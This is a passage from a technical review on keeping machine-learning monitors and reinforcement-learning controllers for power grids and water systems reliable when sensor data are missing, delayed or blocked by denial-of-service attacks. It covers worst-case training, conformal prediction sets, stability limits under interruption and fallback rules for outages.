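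On a weather dataset, the method guaranteed the median prediction against changes to four inputs. The best earlier method guaranteed it against only one and was little or no more accurate. The guarantee holds for gaps of any length, as long as few enough devices are affected. The main drawback is that no model can compare sensors in different groups. In the two-sensor example, a model with only one sensor cannot get its error below 1.9, even while both sensors work, whereas a model with both reaches 1. Voting therefore suits events that many sensors can detect independently, such as the loss of a large generator, but is a poor choice for leak detection or anything that depends on differences between phase angles.

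### Training against the worst removal

Random deletion rarely produces the most harmful loss. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) instead trained a linear classifier against the worst deletion of up to K inputs from each record. In a linear classifier, each input adds to or subtracts from the score for the correct answer, so the worst deletion is easy to find by removing the K inputs that add the most.

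For example, suppose training penalises any score below 1 by the size of the shortfall. One classifier gets contributions of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 from its four inputs, and another gets 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. Both score 1.5, so ordinary training penalises neither. With K = 1, losing the largest contribution lowers the first score to 0.6, a shortfall of 0.4, and the second to 1.1. The second classifier therefore has the lower penalty in worst-case training.

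Finding the best weights means solving a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. But with 1,000 records and 1,000 inputs, this program has on the order of a million variables, compared with about 2,000 for an ordinary support vector machine.

Globerson and Roweis tested the method on handwritten digits, with 50 training examples per digit and up to 150 of 784 pixels deleted at random. As more pixels were deleted, its error rate rose more slowly than the ordinary classifier's. The best K was far smaller than the number of deleted pixels, because random deletion does much less harm than worst-case deletion. On one spam dataset, the method did better even with nothing deleted, probably because the ordinary classifier had overfitted its 50 training emails. On another, its advantage disappeared once more than 20 of 185 word counts were missing, because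 both classifiers then did no better than always choosing the more common class.

These classifiers allow a different deletion for every record, which is harsher than an outage that removes the same device from all records for a while. Globerson and Roweis also considered deleting the same inputs from every record, but found this practical only if there are few enough combinations to check them all. With 20 devices and at most two missing, there are only 211 combinations, so this is practical.

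### Worst-case training for wind forecasts

Stratigakos and Andrianesis applied worst-case training to real data from eight neighbouring wind plants in New York State. The model predicts one plant's output from the last three quarter-hourly readings of all eight plants and a weather-based forecast that is always available. Training works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model on complete data.
2. Delete each measurement in turn, keep the deletion that increases the error most, and continue until the limit is reached or the error stops rising.
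3. Adjust the weights to reduce the error with those measurements missing.
4. Repeat the search and the adjustment until results on separate validation data stop improving.

Repeating the search matters because retraining gives the model new weak points, which is why a single round helped so little in the 2020 test by Ozdagli and colleagues. But the search in step 2 is a shortcut, so it may miss the worst combination.

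A single set of weights that has to withstand every loss becomes too conservative. In the wind study, such a model set the weights on all measurements close to zero and relied on the weather-based forecast. The researchers therefore adjusted the weights on the remaining measurements according to which ones were missing. They also divided the loss patterns into groups with separate weights, using an algorithm to choose the groups for each forecast horizon. For 15-minute forecasts, the algorithm divided the patterns first by whether the plant's own latest reading was present, then by whether the latest reading from a highly correlated neighbour was present. For forecasts of one hour or more, it divided them first by whether a neighbouring plant's latest reading was present. When nothing is missing, the model uses its ordinary weights, so its accuracy on complete data is not reduced.

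In the harshest test, a reporting plant had a 20% chance of dropping out in each quarter-hour, and a plant that had dropped out had a 90% chance of still not reporting in the next. As a result, gaps averaged two and a half hours, and two-thirds of the readings were missing. The table gives the typical error of the linear model with ten groups.

| Forecast horizon | Error with complete data | Error in the harshest test |
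|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.6% | 8.1% |
| 1 hour | 8.0% | 11.3% |
| 2 hours | 12.1% | 14.5% |
| 4 hours | 16.7% | 18.4% |

The 15-minute error in this test was 16.1% with one group, 7.5% with 20, and 7.4% with 100, so 20 well-chosen groups gave nearly all the benefit. This is encouraging for utilities that cannot train a model for every pattern. But the study deleted readings at random, reported results for one plant, and did not test classification, where a small error near an alarm threshold can matter more.

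### When masks are better than imputation

In the wind study, filling gaps with the last value worked best when each gap lasted only 15 minutes, though the adaptive models were almost as good. For longer gaps, the adaptive models were much better because they shifted weight to more recent information. They might have a smaller advantage over a Kalman filter or low-rank completion, which also use more than the last reading.

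Masks add little if the model is linear and the imputation is good. In the two-sensor example, estimating sensor 1 from sensor 2 gave an error of 1.9, the same as that of the best model with a mask. Imputation is also the practical choice if a utility cannot retrain a vendor's model or if operators need to see a value for the missing measurement. A mask can do harm if the reasons for missing data change, as in the earlier example of a link that used to fail mainly during faults.

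Masks matter more when a model must also estimate its uncertainty. Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* that a model can often predict an average well without a mask showing which inputs are missing, but needs one to predict the ends of a range accurately.

### Prediction sets that hold for each pattern

Conformal prediction can produce a set of possible classes as well as a range of values. Its coverage is the share of cases in which the set or range contains the true class or value. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) prove in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* that the intended coverage still holds on average after almost any imputation if the calibration data and the new data have the same kinds of gaps. In their tests on several public datasets, however, coverage for the worst pattern of missing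 values was far below the 90% target.

Their remedy is to hide the same inputs in the calibration data. Suppose a utility has 500 complete calibration records and sensor 1 fails:

1. Delete sensor 1 from all 500 records and fill the gaps as the live system does.
2. Run the model on these records and sort its errors by size.
3. Use the 451st smallest error as the distance from the prediction to each end of the range.

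This gives 90% coverage for that pattern, and the model needs no retraining. The utility can repeat the calculation for any pattern when it occurs, so it does not have to prepare for all million possible patterns in advance. Records that already have other gaps are harder to use. One version of the method discards them, and another keeps them but tends to give wider ranges.

A model's prediction ranges can have correct coverage even when its predictions are inaccurate. When sensor 1 fails, the two-sensor model's 90% range has to widen from about ±1.6 to ±5.2 if the model keeps its original weights, but only to ±2.3 if it uses the best weights for predicting without sensor 1.

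The proof requires losses that are completely at random, and the missingness must reveal nothing about the answer beyond what the full measurements would. Zaffran and colleagues showed in 2024 why some such assumptions are unavoidable. Any method that guarantees coverage 1 − α for every pattern and every possible distribution has to give an infinitely wide range with a probability of at least

1 − α − p·√(n + 1),

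where p is the probability of the pattern and n is the number of records. With 9,999 records, a pattern that occurs once in 1,000 and a target of 90%, this is 0.9 − 0.001 × 100 = 0.8. The range would be useless at least 80% of the time. In simulations, their own method kept its coverage under many kinds of non-random loss, but it could fail when the missingness itself carried information about the answer. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) likewise proves its guarantee only for losses completely at random, though its simulations hold up more widely.

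Newer methods relax the assumptions. In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Fan, Park and colleagues (2025) fill gaps in the calibration data with several plausible values, apply the mask, and reweight the records to correct for how the data came to be missing. In *Beyond Imputation*, Fan, Vo and colleagues (2026) caution that the result depends on how well those weights are estimated. Their newer method avoids imputation by describing each record with its mask and the outputs of many decision trees, which can handle missing values. It then learns how wide the range should be.

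The 2026 method guarantees coverage for each pattern of missing inputs that occurs in the calibration data, and for each missing input, averaged over whatever else is missing with it. The guarantee is only approximate for new patterns. In simulations with a 90% target, coverage was between 90.8% and 93.9% for each missing input. Average coverage was 91.5% when the distribution of the measurements changed with the pattern of missing inputs, compared with 84.8% for a version that used imputed values and a mask. On hospital data with 300 inputs, Fan and colleagues found that the average shortfall was below half a percentage point, but coverage fell below 85% for some patterns that were rare in the calibration data. A utility should therefore add artificial outages to its calibration data. None of these studies used measurements from a grid or a water plant.

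### Declining to answer

Prediction sets give a monitor a simple way to withhold a decision. If the set contains only "fault", the monitor reports a fault. If it contains both "fault" and "normal", the monitor reports an inconclusive result. Similarly, a model that estimates a level can withhold a decision when its predicted range crosses the alarm limit.

The stated coverage does not apply to the definite answers alone. Suppose a monitor processes 1,000 windows with 90% coverage, and in 800 of them its prediction set contains both classes, which gives no definite answer. Those 800 sets always include the correct class, so all 100 permitted errors may fall among the other 200, and half of the definite answers could be wrong. A utility should measure the error rate of definite answers separately for each important loss pattern and report it with the share of windows that had no definite answer.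 It should also count the events that occurred during those windows, because the error rate does not include them.

### Loss that an attacker chooses

A coverage guarantee that holds only on average across loss patterns offers little protection against an attacker. Suppose one loss pattern occurs 1% of the time and has 50% coverage, while coverage is 90.4% the rest of the time. The average is 90%, but if an attacker causes that pattern and keeps it in place, coverage drops to 50%.

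Calibrating for each pattern solves this problem if the attacker's choice does not depend on the state of the system. The range then has the right coverage for whichever devices are missing, however often that pattern occurs. The guarantee fails if the timing of the loss depends on the measurements or on the value being estimated. A 90% range misses the true value 10% of the time, and if an outage occurred only at those times, coverage during the outage would be zero. Nobody could time an outage so precisely, but one that coincides with a deliberately caused fault has a similar, weaker effect. The 2024 impossibility result means that no method can remove this weakness in general and still give useful ranges for rare patterns.

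Attacks that alter inputs also break conformal prediction's usual coverage guarantee, as Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*. Their method restores the guarantee by calculating how far an altered input could move a neural network's output. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) instead calibrates on attacked data, which keeps coverage close to its 90% target, between about 87% and 93%, over a wider range of attack strengths. Protection against small alterations may not extend to missing data, because replacing a voltage of 1.00 with zero is a very large change. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) also handles changes to sparse binary data, but its coverage holds only on average over all inputs.

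Worst-case training makes a model less sensitive to deliberately chosen losses, but it doesn't guarantee the model's answers on new data. The voting method guarantees that the answer stays the same when inputs from up to a calculated number of devices are lost, whichever devices an attacker chooses and whenever the loss occurs. However, an answer that was wrong with complete data may stay wrong. An attacker who cannot change the answer may still be able to block enough inputs to make a cautious monitor decline to answer. Declining is safer than a false "normal", as long as operators have another way to judge the state of the system.

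## Keeping learned controllers stable when observations are lost or late

A learned monitor that receives old data may give a wrong result, but this does not directly affect the tank or grid it monitors. A learned controller issues commands, such as opening a valve, charging a battery or cutting a solar farm's output. A command based on an old state changes the next state in the wrong way. The controller then responds to that change, again too late, and the errors can build up.

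Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries commands, usually in a simulator, and learns to prefer those that earn the most reward. Researchers call the resulting model a policy.

### How delay turns a correction into a disturbance

Suppose a tank's level has been steady at 10 centimetres above its target. Each minute, a controller corrects the level by half the error in its latest reading. With fresh readings, the error falls to 5, 2.5 and 1.25 centimetres. With readings that are three minutes old, the controller keeps draining the tank after the level has fallen below the target. The level falls to 12.5 centimetres below the target, then rises to 15 above it, and the swings keep growing. With two-minute-old readings, the swings would die out. In a monitor, which does not change the level, a three-minute delay would only make the reports three minutes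 late.

For a regular oscillation, engineers express a delay as a phase lag:

lag in degrees = 360 · f · delay,

where f is the frequency in hertz and the delay is in seconds. In large grids, generators in one region can swing slowly against those in another. A damping controller pushes against the motion, most strongly when the motion is fastest. If the push is late, only part of it opposes the motion, and that part is proportional to the cosine of the lag. For a 0.5 Hz oscillation, which takes two seconds per cycle, the figures are:

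| Delay | Phase lag | Damping compared with no delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 36° | 81% |
| 0.5 seconds | 90° | None |
| 0.75 seconds | 135° | −71% (the push strengthens the swing) |
| 1 second | 180° | −100% |

When a delay makes the control action lag by 90 degrees, the controller pushes hardest at the turning points of the swing. Over a full cycle, it adds as much energy as it removes, so a simple damping action no longer damps the oscillation. Faster oscillations tolerate less delay. At 1 Hz, a delay of 0.2 seconds causes a lag of 72 degrees and leaves 31% of the damping.

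Such delays are plausible. In the simulated 39-bus grid described earlier, two levels of data concentrators could each wait up to 100 milliseconds, for a total of up to 0.2 seconds, not counting transmission and computing. A designer can compensate for a known delay by shifting the signal forward, but a fixed shift suits only one delay. If the shift is set for 0.2 seconds and the delay rises to 0.5 seconds, the push is still 54 degrees late and only 59% of the damping remains.

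### How much interruption a controller can withstand

The critical arrival rate for Kalman filters, described earlier, applies when losses are random, but an attacker need not follow any probability distribution. De Persis and Tesi (2015), in *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service*, therefore assume only limits on how often and for how long an attacker can interrupt communication. They consider equipment that follows linear equations and a controller whose command is proportional to the measured state. During an interruption, neither measurements nor commands get through, and the equipment keeps using the last command it received.

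Their two limits apply to every period of length L:

- Frequency: at most η + L/τ_D interruptions begin in the period.
- Duration: communication is down for at most κ + L/T in total.

In the long run, interruptions begin at most once every τ_D seconds on average and take up at most 1/T of the time. The constants η and κ allow for a cluster of interruptions or one long outage.

Feng and Tesi (2016), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, summarise the resulting condition for a controller that attempts a transmission every Δ seconds. The system stays stable if

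1/T + Δ/τ_D < ω1/(ω1 + ω2).

The proof uses a quantity V that is roughly proportional to the square of the system's deviation from its target. While communication works, V shrinks at a rate of at least ω1, and during an interruption it grows at a rate of at most ω2. If the controller lacks fresh data for a share s of the time, V shrinks in the long run if ω1·(1 − s) > ω2·s, that is, if s < ω1/(ω1 + ω2). The share s includes the interruptions themselves, 1/T, and the wait of up to Δ for the next attempt after each interruption, which adds Δ/τ_D.

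Suppose ω1 is 0.2 per second, ω2 is 1 per second and the controller transmits every 0.1 seconds. The right-hand side is then 0.2/1.2, or about 0.167.

| Interruptions | 1/T | Δ/τ_D | Sum | Stability guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds long, every 20 seconds | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.105 | Yes |
| 0.05 seconds long, every 0.5 seconds | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | No |

Both patterns interrupt communication 10% of the time, but the short, frequent interruptions can block many more transmission attempts. A utility should therefore log the number of interruptions as well as their total length. A system that fails the condition may still be stable, because ω1 and ω2 are worst-case bounds.

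Deviations may still grow large when the condition is met. The bound on V contains the factor e^(κ·(ω1 + ω2)). When κ is 5 seconds, this factor is e^6, or about 400, so the deviation itself could grow about twentyfold before it shrinks. Protective equipment might well have shut the process down by then.

Feng and Tesi improve the limit by adding a predictor to the controller. The predictor runs a model of the equipment during the gap, bases commands on the predicted state, and resets to the measured state whenever a reading arrives. The condition then becomes

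1/T + Δ/τ_D < 1.

This is the best possible limit, because once the sum reaches 1, the attacker may be able to block every message. Below 1, the gap between successful transmissions is at most

(κ + η·Δ)/(1 − 1/T − Δ/τ_D) + Δ.

If κ is 2 seconds, η is 1 and Δ is 0.1 seconds, the longest gap is about 2.4 seconds when the sum is 0.105 and 21 seconds when it is 0.9. If prediction errors double every two seconds, an error can grow 2.3-fold during the shorter gap and about 1,500-fold during the longer one. With a sum of 0.9, the system is stable only in the mathematical sense that its deviations have some limit.

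The predictor needs an accurate model. Feng and Tesi assume that only the link from the sensor to the controller fails, but a remote predictor cannot help if its commands do not reach the equipment. *Networked Systems under Denial-of-Service* (2017) considers interruptions in both directions and compares remote controllers with ones beside the equipment.

### Why the guarantee does not cover a neural network

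The linear result does not apply directly to a neural network, whose output is not proportional to its input. De Persis and Tesi (2014), in *On Resilient Control of Nonlinear Systems under Denial-of-Service*, extended the approach to nonlinear systems, but they need more information about the system. The designer must know a suitable V, called a Lyapunov function, and must be able to show that it shrinks when the controller has accurate measurements. The designer also needs a bound on how much a measurement error can make V grow, and the process must not run away faster than exponentially while the controller is cut off. With these, the permitted share of interruption is again ω1/(ω1 + ω2). (The theorem as printed has this fraction upside down, judging by the decay rate that the paper derives.)

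Reinforcement learning normally provides none of these quantities. However often a policy has kept a simulated grid stable, nobody can calculate its ω1 and ω2 without a Lyapunov function. *CALF* (Purves and Liò, 2026) describes deep reinforcement-learning policies as black-box functions with no similar guarantees. The conditions described earlier for recurrent networks ensure that a network's internal state recovers after an outage, but they do not by themselves ensure that the equipment recovers.

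Some controllers designed from data do have such guarantees. *Data-driven control of network systems* (2025) reviews a method that uses the same kind of limits on DoS and achieves the maximum possible resilience for a system that is unstable without control. The method has a stability analysis, which a policy trained by trial and error lacks.

A utility that uses a neural-network controller can still use the theory to calculate the limits for a simple linear controller, and keep that controller as a fallback. It can also test the neural-network controller in simulation on many interruption patterns that satisfy the two limits, including the harshest it can find. These tests can reveal failures but cannot rule them out.

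### Giving a policy its recent commands

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the present state and command are enough to predict what happens next, apart from chance. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, explains that delay breaks this assumption. When a policy receives an old state, what happens next also depends on the commands it has issued since that state was measured.

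The simplest remedy is to add those commands to the policy's input. In the tank example, suppose the latest reading is three minutes old and shows an error of 10 centimetres. Since then, the controller has ordered reductions of 5, 2.5 and 1.25 centimetres. Subtracting them gives a present error of 1.25 centimetres, so the next correction should be 0.625 centimetres instead of 5. The calculation fails if customer demand has changed since the reading, because the past commands don't reflect that change.

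The problem grows exponentially with the delay. If a policy can choose among four commands and the delay is ten steps, each state has 4^10, or about a million, possible command histories. Purves and Liò cite a proof that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case. Neural networks don't have to store each history separately, but Alves Neto notes that the larger input can make learning slower and less effective.

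Talli, Mason and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding*, tested this remedy by giving the recent commands to PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on 25 simulated robot tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. With fixed delays of 10 to 30 milliseconds, PPO's average reward was 35–45% below what the best method earned without delay. With random delays recorded on 5G equipment, it was 80% below. Delay does not account for the whole gap, because PPO was already the weaker method without it.

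### Predicting the present state

A policy can also estimate the present state with a model of the equipment, as Feng and Tesi's predictor does, but learn that model from data. Talli and colleagues' own method, HR3L, does this. A program at the sensor learns a compact description of the state and a rule for how each command changes it. The controller applies the rule once for every missing time step.

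HR3L did better than PPO in 21 of the 25 tasks with delay. The researchers also tested burst loss, using a link that alternated between periods of 1% loss and periods of 40% or 70% loss. PPO lost more than 30% of its reward in ten tasks, and in nine of those HR3L lost less than 5% of its reward. But HR3L failed to learn three of the 25 tasks properly, so a utility would have to check that the method can learn to control its own equipment.

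Random delays can also make readings arrive out of order. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025) handle this by correcting earlier estimates when late readings arrive, much as a Kalman filter does, but they use a learned model of the equipment.

They compared this method with two simple ones in simulated robot-arm tasks that used camera images. The first sends zero commands until a new reading arrives, and the second treats the latest available reading as current. Each attempt lasted 50 time steps.

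| Task | Delay in steps | Success with zero commands while waiting | Success with the latest reading | Success with the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button behind a wall | 0–5 | 0% | 99% | 90% |
| Slide a plate | 0–5 | 0% | 69% | 97% |
| Reach a target | 0–5 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Press a button behind a wall | About 20 | Not tested | 12% | 91% |
| Slide a plate | About 20 | Not tested | 5% | 45% |
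| Reach a target | About 20 | Not tested | 25% | 100% |

Acting on the latest reading worked well enough for short delays in two of the three tasks, and slightly better than the learned model for pressing the button. The learned model was far better for long delays. In a fourth task, closing a drawer, both approaches succeeded in at least 97% of attempts at every delay tested, so the benefit of prediction depends on the task. In other simulated tasks, where each reading showed the complete state, rival methods sometimes beat the learned model. For example, when delays ranged from 0 to 20 steps, a simpler method earned 43% more reward at making a two-legged robot run.

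Karamzade and colleagues also trained a policy without delay and added the state estimator only when running it. This policy did worse than one trained under delay in three of six tasks, about as well in two and better in one. The approach may be useful to utilities, which could add an estimator to an existing policy without retraining it. But small prediction errors accumulate over a long gap, and the amount of recalculation grows with the longest delay.

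Grid controllers often receive readings of different ages from different sites. In *Rainbow Delay Compensation*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem in computer games where several players cooperate and each sees the others with different delays. Without compensation, teams won almost none of their matches in two of three combat games. The researchers trained a model to reconstruct the present observation. They first gave the players undelayed observations, then gradually replaced these with reconstructed ones. In some of the simpler games, the teams then did as well as they did without delay.

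Fu and colleagues compared reconstructing the observation in a single calculation with advancing it one time step at a time. In one game with a delay of six steps, the single calculation took about 0.004 seconds and the step-by-step method 0.02. The single calculation's performance worsened faster as delays increased, particularly when they exceeded those in training. The step-by-step method seems safer if there is time for it, because an attacker or a failing link may cause longer delays than those in training.

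### Memory and training under bad conditions

A recurrent policy keeps an internal state that summarises past observations, so the designer does not have to choose how many to include. It can learn to remember that a pump started a moment ago or that a reading has not changed for several steps. Alves Neto points out that recurrent policies need more memory and computation during training, and that learning becomes harder when a reward depends on events far in the past.

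Memory alone does not make a policy robust to delay. Purves and Liò gave every policy the same LSTM in a simple game of finding a key and opening a door. A policy trained without delay or loss succeeded in 94% of attempts under those conditions, but in only 44% over a poor Wi-Fi connection. A policy trained with simulated delay and loss succeeded in 89% of attempts without delay or loss and 74% over the Wi-Fi connection. The first policy had not learned to use its memory for late observations because its training included none.

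Their other task was balancing a simulated pole on a cart for up to 500 time steps. The simulation ran on a small computer, and a desktop computer sent it commands over a real Wi-Fi network. The normal connection had an average delay of 30 milliseconds and lost 2% of messages. For the degraded connection, the researchers raised the average delay to 80 milliseconds, with large variations, and the loss rate to 10%.

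| Training conditions | Steps balanced without a network | Over normal Wi-Fi | Over degraded Wi-Fi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay or loss | 495 | 173 | 92 |
| Constant delay of 50 milliseconds | 482 | 348 | 218 |
| Variable delay and loss | 476 | 442 | 378 |

Training with variable delay and loss reduced performance by only 4% under perfect conditions and quadrupled it on the degraded connection. Training with constant delay gave less protection, and those policies balanced the pole for 218 steps. A second table in the paper gives 275 steps for what seems to be the same training, which narrows the difference but does not remove it. Policies trained with only random delay balanced the pole for 315 steps, and those trained with only loss managed 308.

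Purves and Liò conclude that variable delay and loss do more harm than constant delay. Their results show something slightly different, that training with variable delay and loss prepares a policy better for a poor connection. They did not test deliberate interference or long outages, so a utility would have to add those to the training, based on its own logs, just as it would for a monitor.

The effect of a delay depends on how fast the process changes, so delays in milliseconds from robot and game results do not carry over directly to a grid. A delay of 80 milliseconds is long for a falling pole but hardly matters for a reservoir that takes hours to fill. It is more useful to compare the delay with the time the process takes to change noticeably, or to calculate the phase lag if the process oscillates.

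### Local control when the link fails

A controller beside the equipment can keep working without the wide-area network. In Purves and Liò's balancing task over normal Wi-Fi, a policy lasted 472 steps on the computer that ran the cart and 448 on a remote desktop. Running the policy locally cut the typical delay from 38 to 6 milliseconds. Splitting the work, with the local computer keeping the pole upright and the desktop returning the cart to the centre, gave 465 steps. The differences are small because the connection was fairly good.

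Infrastructure suits a division of work in which local equipment can make fast corrections using its own measurements while a remote policy adjusts targets every few minutes. If the link fails, the local controller continues with the last targets, which usually go out of date more slowly than individual commands.

Local control works only if local measurements contain the necessary information. A solar inverter can reduce its output when the voltage at its own terminals is too high, but it cannot detect an overloaded cable several streets away. Two local controllers can also work against each other if neither receives information about the other's actions.

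### A grid study from July 2026

*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) tests a learned policy for grids where solar panels, electric cars and heat pumps can overload local cables or push voltages outside their limits. The policy decides how much to reduce generation or consumption at each controllable site.

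The researchers simulated a year of future operation in 15-minute steps, using the layout of a real German low-voltage grid. The controller could observe and adjust only 10% of the buses. At each step, a random forest predicted whether any limit was violated anywhere in the grid. If so, a neural network determined the reductions.

| Conditions | Reduction in total violations | Violations the random forest missed |
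|---|---|---|
| Accurate measurements and grid data | 98.9% | 0.3% |
| Measurement noise | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| Training on inaccurate grid data | 79.6% | 9.2% |

Noise had little effect, but errors in the assumed cable properties mattered, even though they were typically only about 5%. The random forest missed more violations, and the neural network tended to reduce power too little. With accurate data, the controller had measurements from only one bus in ten, yet it cut less than twice as much power as an ideal calculation with data from the whole grid.

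The study did not test delayed or lost measurements. The 90% of buses that the controller could not observe were also missing throughout training, so the policy learned to act without them. Losing one of the remaining sensors during operation would be a missingness shift, and the result could be much worse. If software replaced the lost reading with a normal voltage, the random forest might detect no violation, and the controller would then do nothing.

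Late readings could cause the opposite problem. The controller can act several times in a row, and it relies on seeing the effect of each action before choosing the next. Suppose a cable is overloaded by 10 kilowatts, and a controller adds to its previous reduction at each step. If it receives the same outdated reading three times, it may cut 30 kilowatts. Hoppe and colleagues name communication delays and tests with physical equipment as future work.

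Of these recent experiments, only theirs used a grid simulator. The others used simulated robots or games, though Purves and Liò sent the messages over a real network and Talli and colleagues used recorded 5G delays. None of the experiments controlled equipment in service. The evidence that training and prediction help is therefore fairly strong for simulated machines, but for grid and water controllers it rests mostly on analogy.

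### Which command to use during an outage

When no new command arrives, the equipment can hold the last command, set the command to zero or move to a preset value. De Persis and Tesi assume in their 2015 paper that it holds the last command. In an earlier version, *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (2013), they mention setting the command to zero as an alternative and treat it as a simpler variant of the same problem. Both choices fit into their theory, but they can have very different effects on real equipment.

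For example, suppose a deviation grows by 20% per step without control, and the controller normally subtracts 0.7 times the latest reading, which halves the deviation. In one case, the controller measures a passing deviation of 10 and applies −7, which reduces the deviation to 5 just as the link fails. In the other, a steady load adds 3 per step, and a constant command of −3 has been cancelling it exactly.

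| Command during the outage | Passing deviation: 5 at first, then | Steady load: 0 at first, then |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last command | −1, −8.2, −16.8 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Set to zero | 6, 7.2, 8.6 | 3, 6.6, 10.9 |

Holding the last command is right for the part that balances a steady load but wrong for the part that corrects a passing deviation, so it seems sensible to keep the two separate. An ordinary program could set the steady part, and the learned policy could add a correction that fades to zero when messages stop. For the 0.5 Hz oscillation, this would end the damping action instead of leaving a battery stuck at the power it was delivering when the link failed.

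Each choice can be wrong in practice:

- Holding the last command is wrong for a pump that is filling a tank. If the water is 40 centimetres below the rim and rising by 2 centimetres a minute, the tank overflows after 20 minutes.
- Zero is wrong for a pump that maintains pressure in a supply network. The pump stops, and customers lose pressure although nothing was wrong with the pump.
- A preset value is wrong if conditions differ from those its designer had in mind. Limiting a solar farm to 30% of its capacity may protect a weak line on a normal day, but it makes matters worse if a large power station fails during the same outage.

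A preset value can also disrupt the power supply when many sites switch to it at once. If 30 farms that each produce 40 megawatts all fall back to 10 megawatts, the grid suddenly loses 900 megawatts. Having the farms wait different lengths of time before switching, or change their output gradually, would spread out the drop. The 30 Polish farms that lost communication in December 2025 kept generating, which avoided such a drop, but grid companies could not reduce the farms' output remotely.

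A command of zero closes a valve if commands specify the valve's position, but if they specify a change in position, it leaves the valve where it is, which is the same as holding. If a policy trained on one convention is installed on equipment that uses the other, a harmless default could cause a shutdown.

The rule for an outage has to be stored in the equipment, because a remote controller cannot send it once the link has failed. The equipment also needs a heartbeat signal to distinguish a lost link from a controller that has no changes to send. For the tank, the rule could be to hold the pump's speed for five minutes, then hand control to a local level switch and call an operator. Like the gap limit for a monitor, the five-minute limit should be based on the fastest change that matters.

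## Deciding when to stop relying on a model and how to return it to service

A preset rule can keep a pump or an inverter in a reasonable state when commands stop arriving. Utilities need similar rules for how far to trust a model, and they should write them before an outage, because operators who have just lost many of their displays have no time to debate the question.

### Four modes of operation

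Operators usually have alternatives to switching a model off. The table gives possible rules for a hypothetical monitor that detects burst water mains and can close valves automatically.

| Mode | When it applies | What the model may do |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | All important inputs are present and recent | Raise alarms and close valves |
| Continue with a warning | An important input has been missing for one minute | The same, but the display shows which inputs are missing and how old the others are |
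| Advice only | The gap has lasted 30 minutes, or the model often declines to answer | Raise alarms, but an operator decides whether to close a valve |
| Fallback | The gap has lasted two hours, or nobody has tested the model with this combination of missing inputs | Nothing; software records its output for later study |

Ordinary software outside the model should use the loss and age checks described earlier to choose the mode, because the model's confidence may not fall when data stop arriving.

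The rule should limit the total time missing over, say, the past three hours as well as the length of each gap, because a timer that restarts whenever data return does not add up repeated short gaps. If repeated firewall reboots like those of March 2019 cut communication for four minutes out of every 20 over ten hours, the monitor would lose two hours of data in total, but the gap timer would never pass four minutes. To keep the monitor from switching back and forth between modes, the rule should require a longer period of good data to move up a mode than the period of lost data that moved it down.

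### How long to wait before switching

Suppose the fallback is a crew that drives out to read gauges. If the utility sends the crew at every short gap, it wastes money and tires its staff, but if it waits too long, it may miss a burst. The best time to switch depends on four quantities:

- λ is the number of bursts per hour.
- C is the cost of missing one.
- k is the growth, per hour of gap, in the chance that the model misses a burst.
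- S is the cost of switching to the fallback.

The growth of the model's error enters through k, which the utility can measure by replaying recorded bursts with gaps of different lengths. After t hours without data, the extra chance of a miss is k·t, so continuing costs an average of λ·C·k·t per hour. Added up from the start of the gap to time T, this comes to λ·C·k·T²/2. A reasonable rule is to switch when this sum reaches the cost of switching:

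T = √(2·S/(λ·C·k)).

Suppose there is one burst per 1,000 hours, a missed burst costs $1 million, the chance of a miss grows by 20 percentage points per hour, and sending the crew costs $400. The expected loss after T hours is 1,000 × 0.2 × T²/2, or 100·T² dollars. It reaches the $400 cost of sending the crew at two hours, the limit in the table above.

The utility can apply this rule without forecasting how long the gap will last. If data return in under two hours, it has incurred less than $400 in expected losses and avoided the cost of switching. If the gap lasts longer, it has incurred $400 in expected losses and paid $400 for the crew, twice what switching at once would have cost. Its total cost is therefore never more than twice that of the best choice in hindsight. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, in which a beginner rents skis until the total rent equals the price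 of a pair, and then buys.

A utility that knows how long its gaps usually last can do better. The next table gives the expected cost of 100 gaps, of which 90 last five minutes and 10 are long.

| Rule | Long gaps last one hour | Long gaps last 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Switch at once | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Switch after just over five minutes | $4,100 | $4,100 |
| Switch after two hours | $1,100 | $8,100 |
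| Never switch | $1,100 | $95,100 |

If most long gaps last 12 hours, waiting two hours gains nothing, because a gap that lasts more than five minutes will almost certainly last more than two hours. There is also no reason to wait when engineers already know the cause and it rules out a quick recovery. At the Polish wind and solar farms, for example, the wrecked RTUs needed repair or replacement.

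The square root makes the limit fairly insensitive to bad estimates. If a missed burst costs four times the estimate, the limit falls from two hours to one. During a hard frost that makes bursts ten times as likely, it falls to 38 minutes. A poor fallback lengthens the limit. If the crew would miss 30% of bursts, the model is the better choice for the first 1.5 hours, and counting losses only after that gives a limit of 3.5 hours.

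The calculation uses averages, so it can permit a gap long enough for a tank to overflow. The limit set by the fastest dangerous event, described earlier, should override it. Where a missed event could kill people, a utility will probably want to set the limit from safety requirements and use the formula only to check whether a shorter limit would save money.

### What control-centre outages show about base rates

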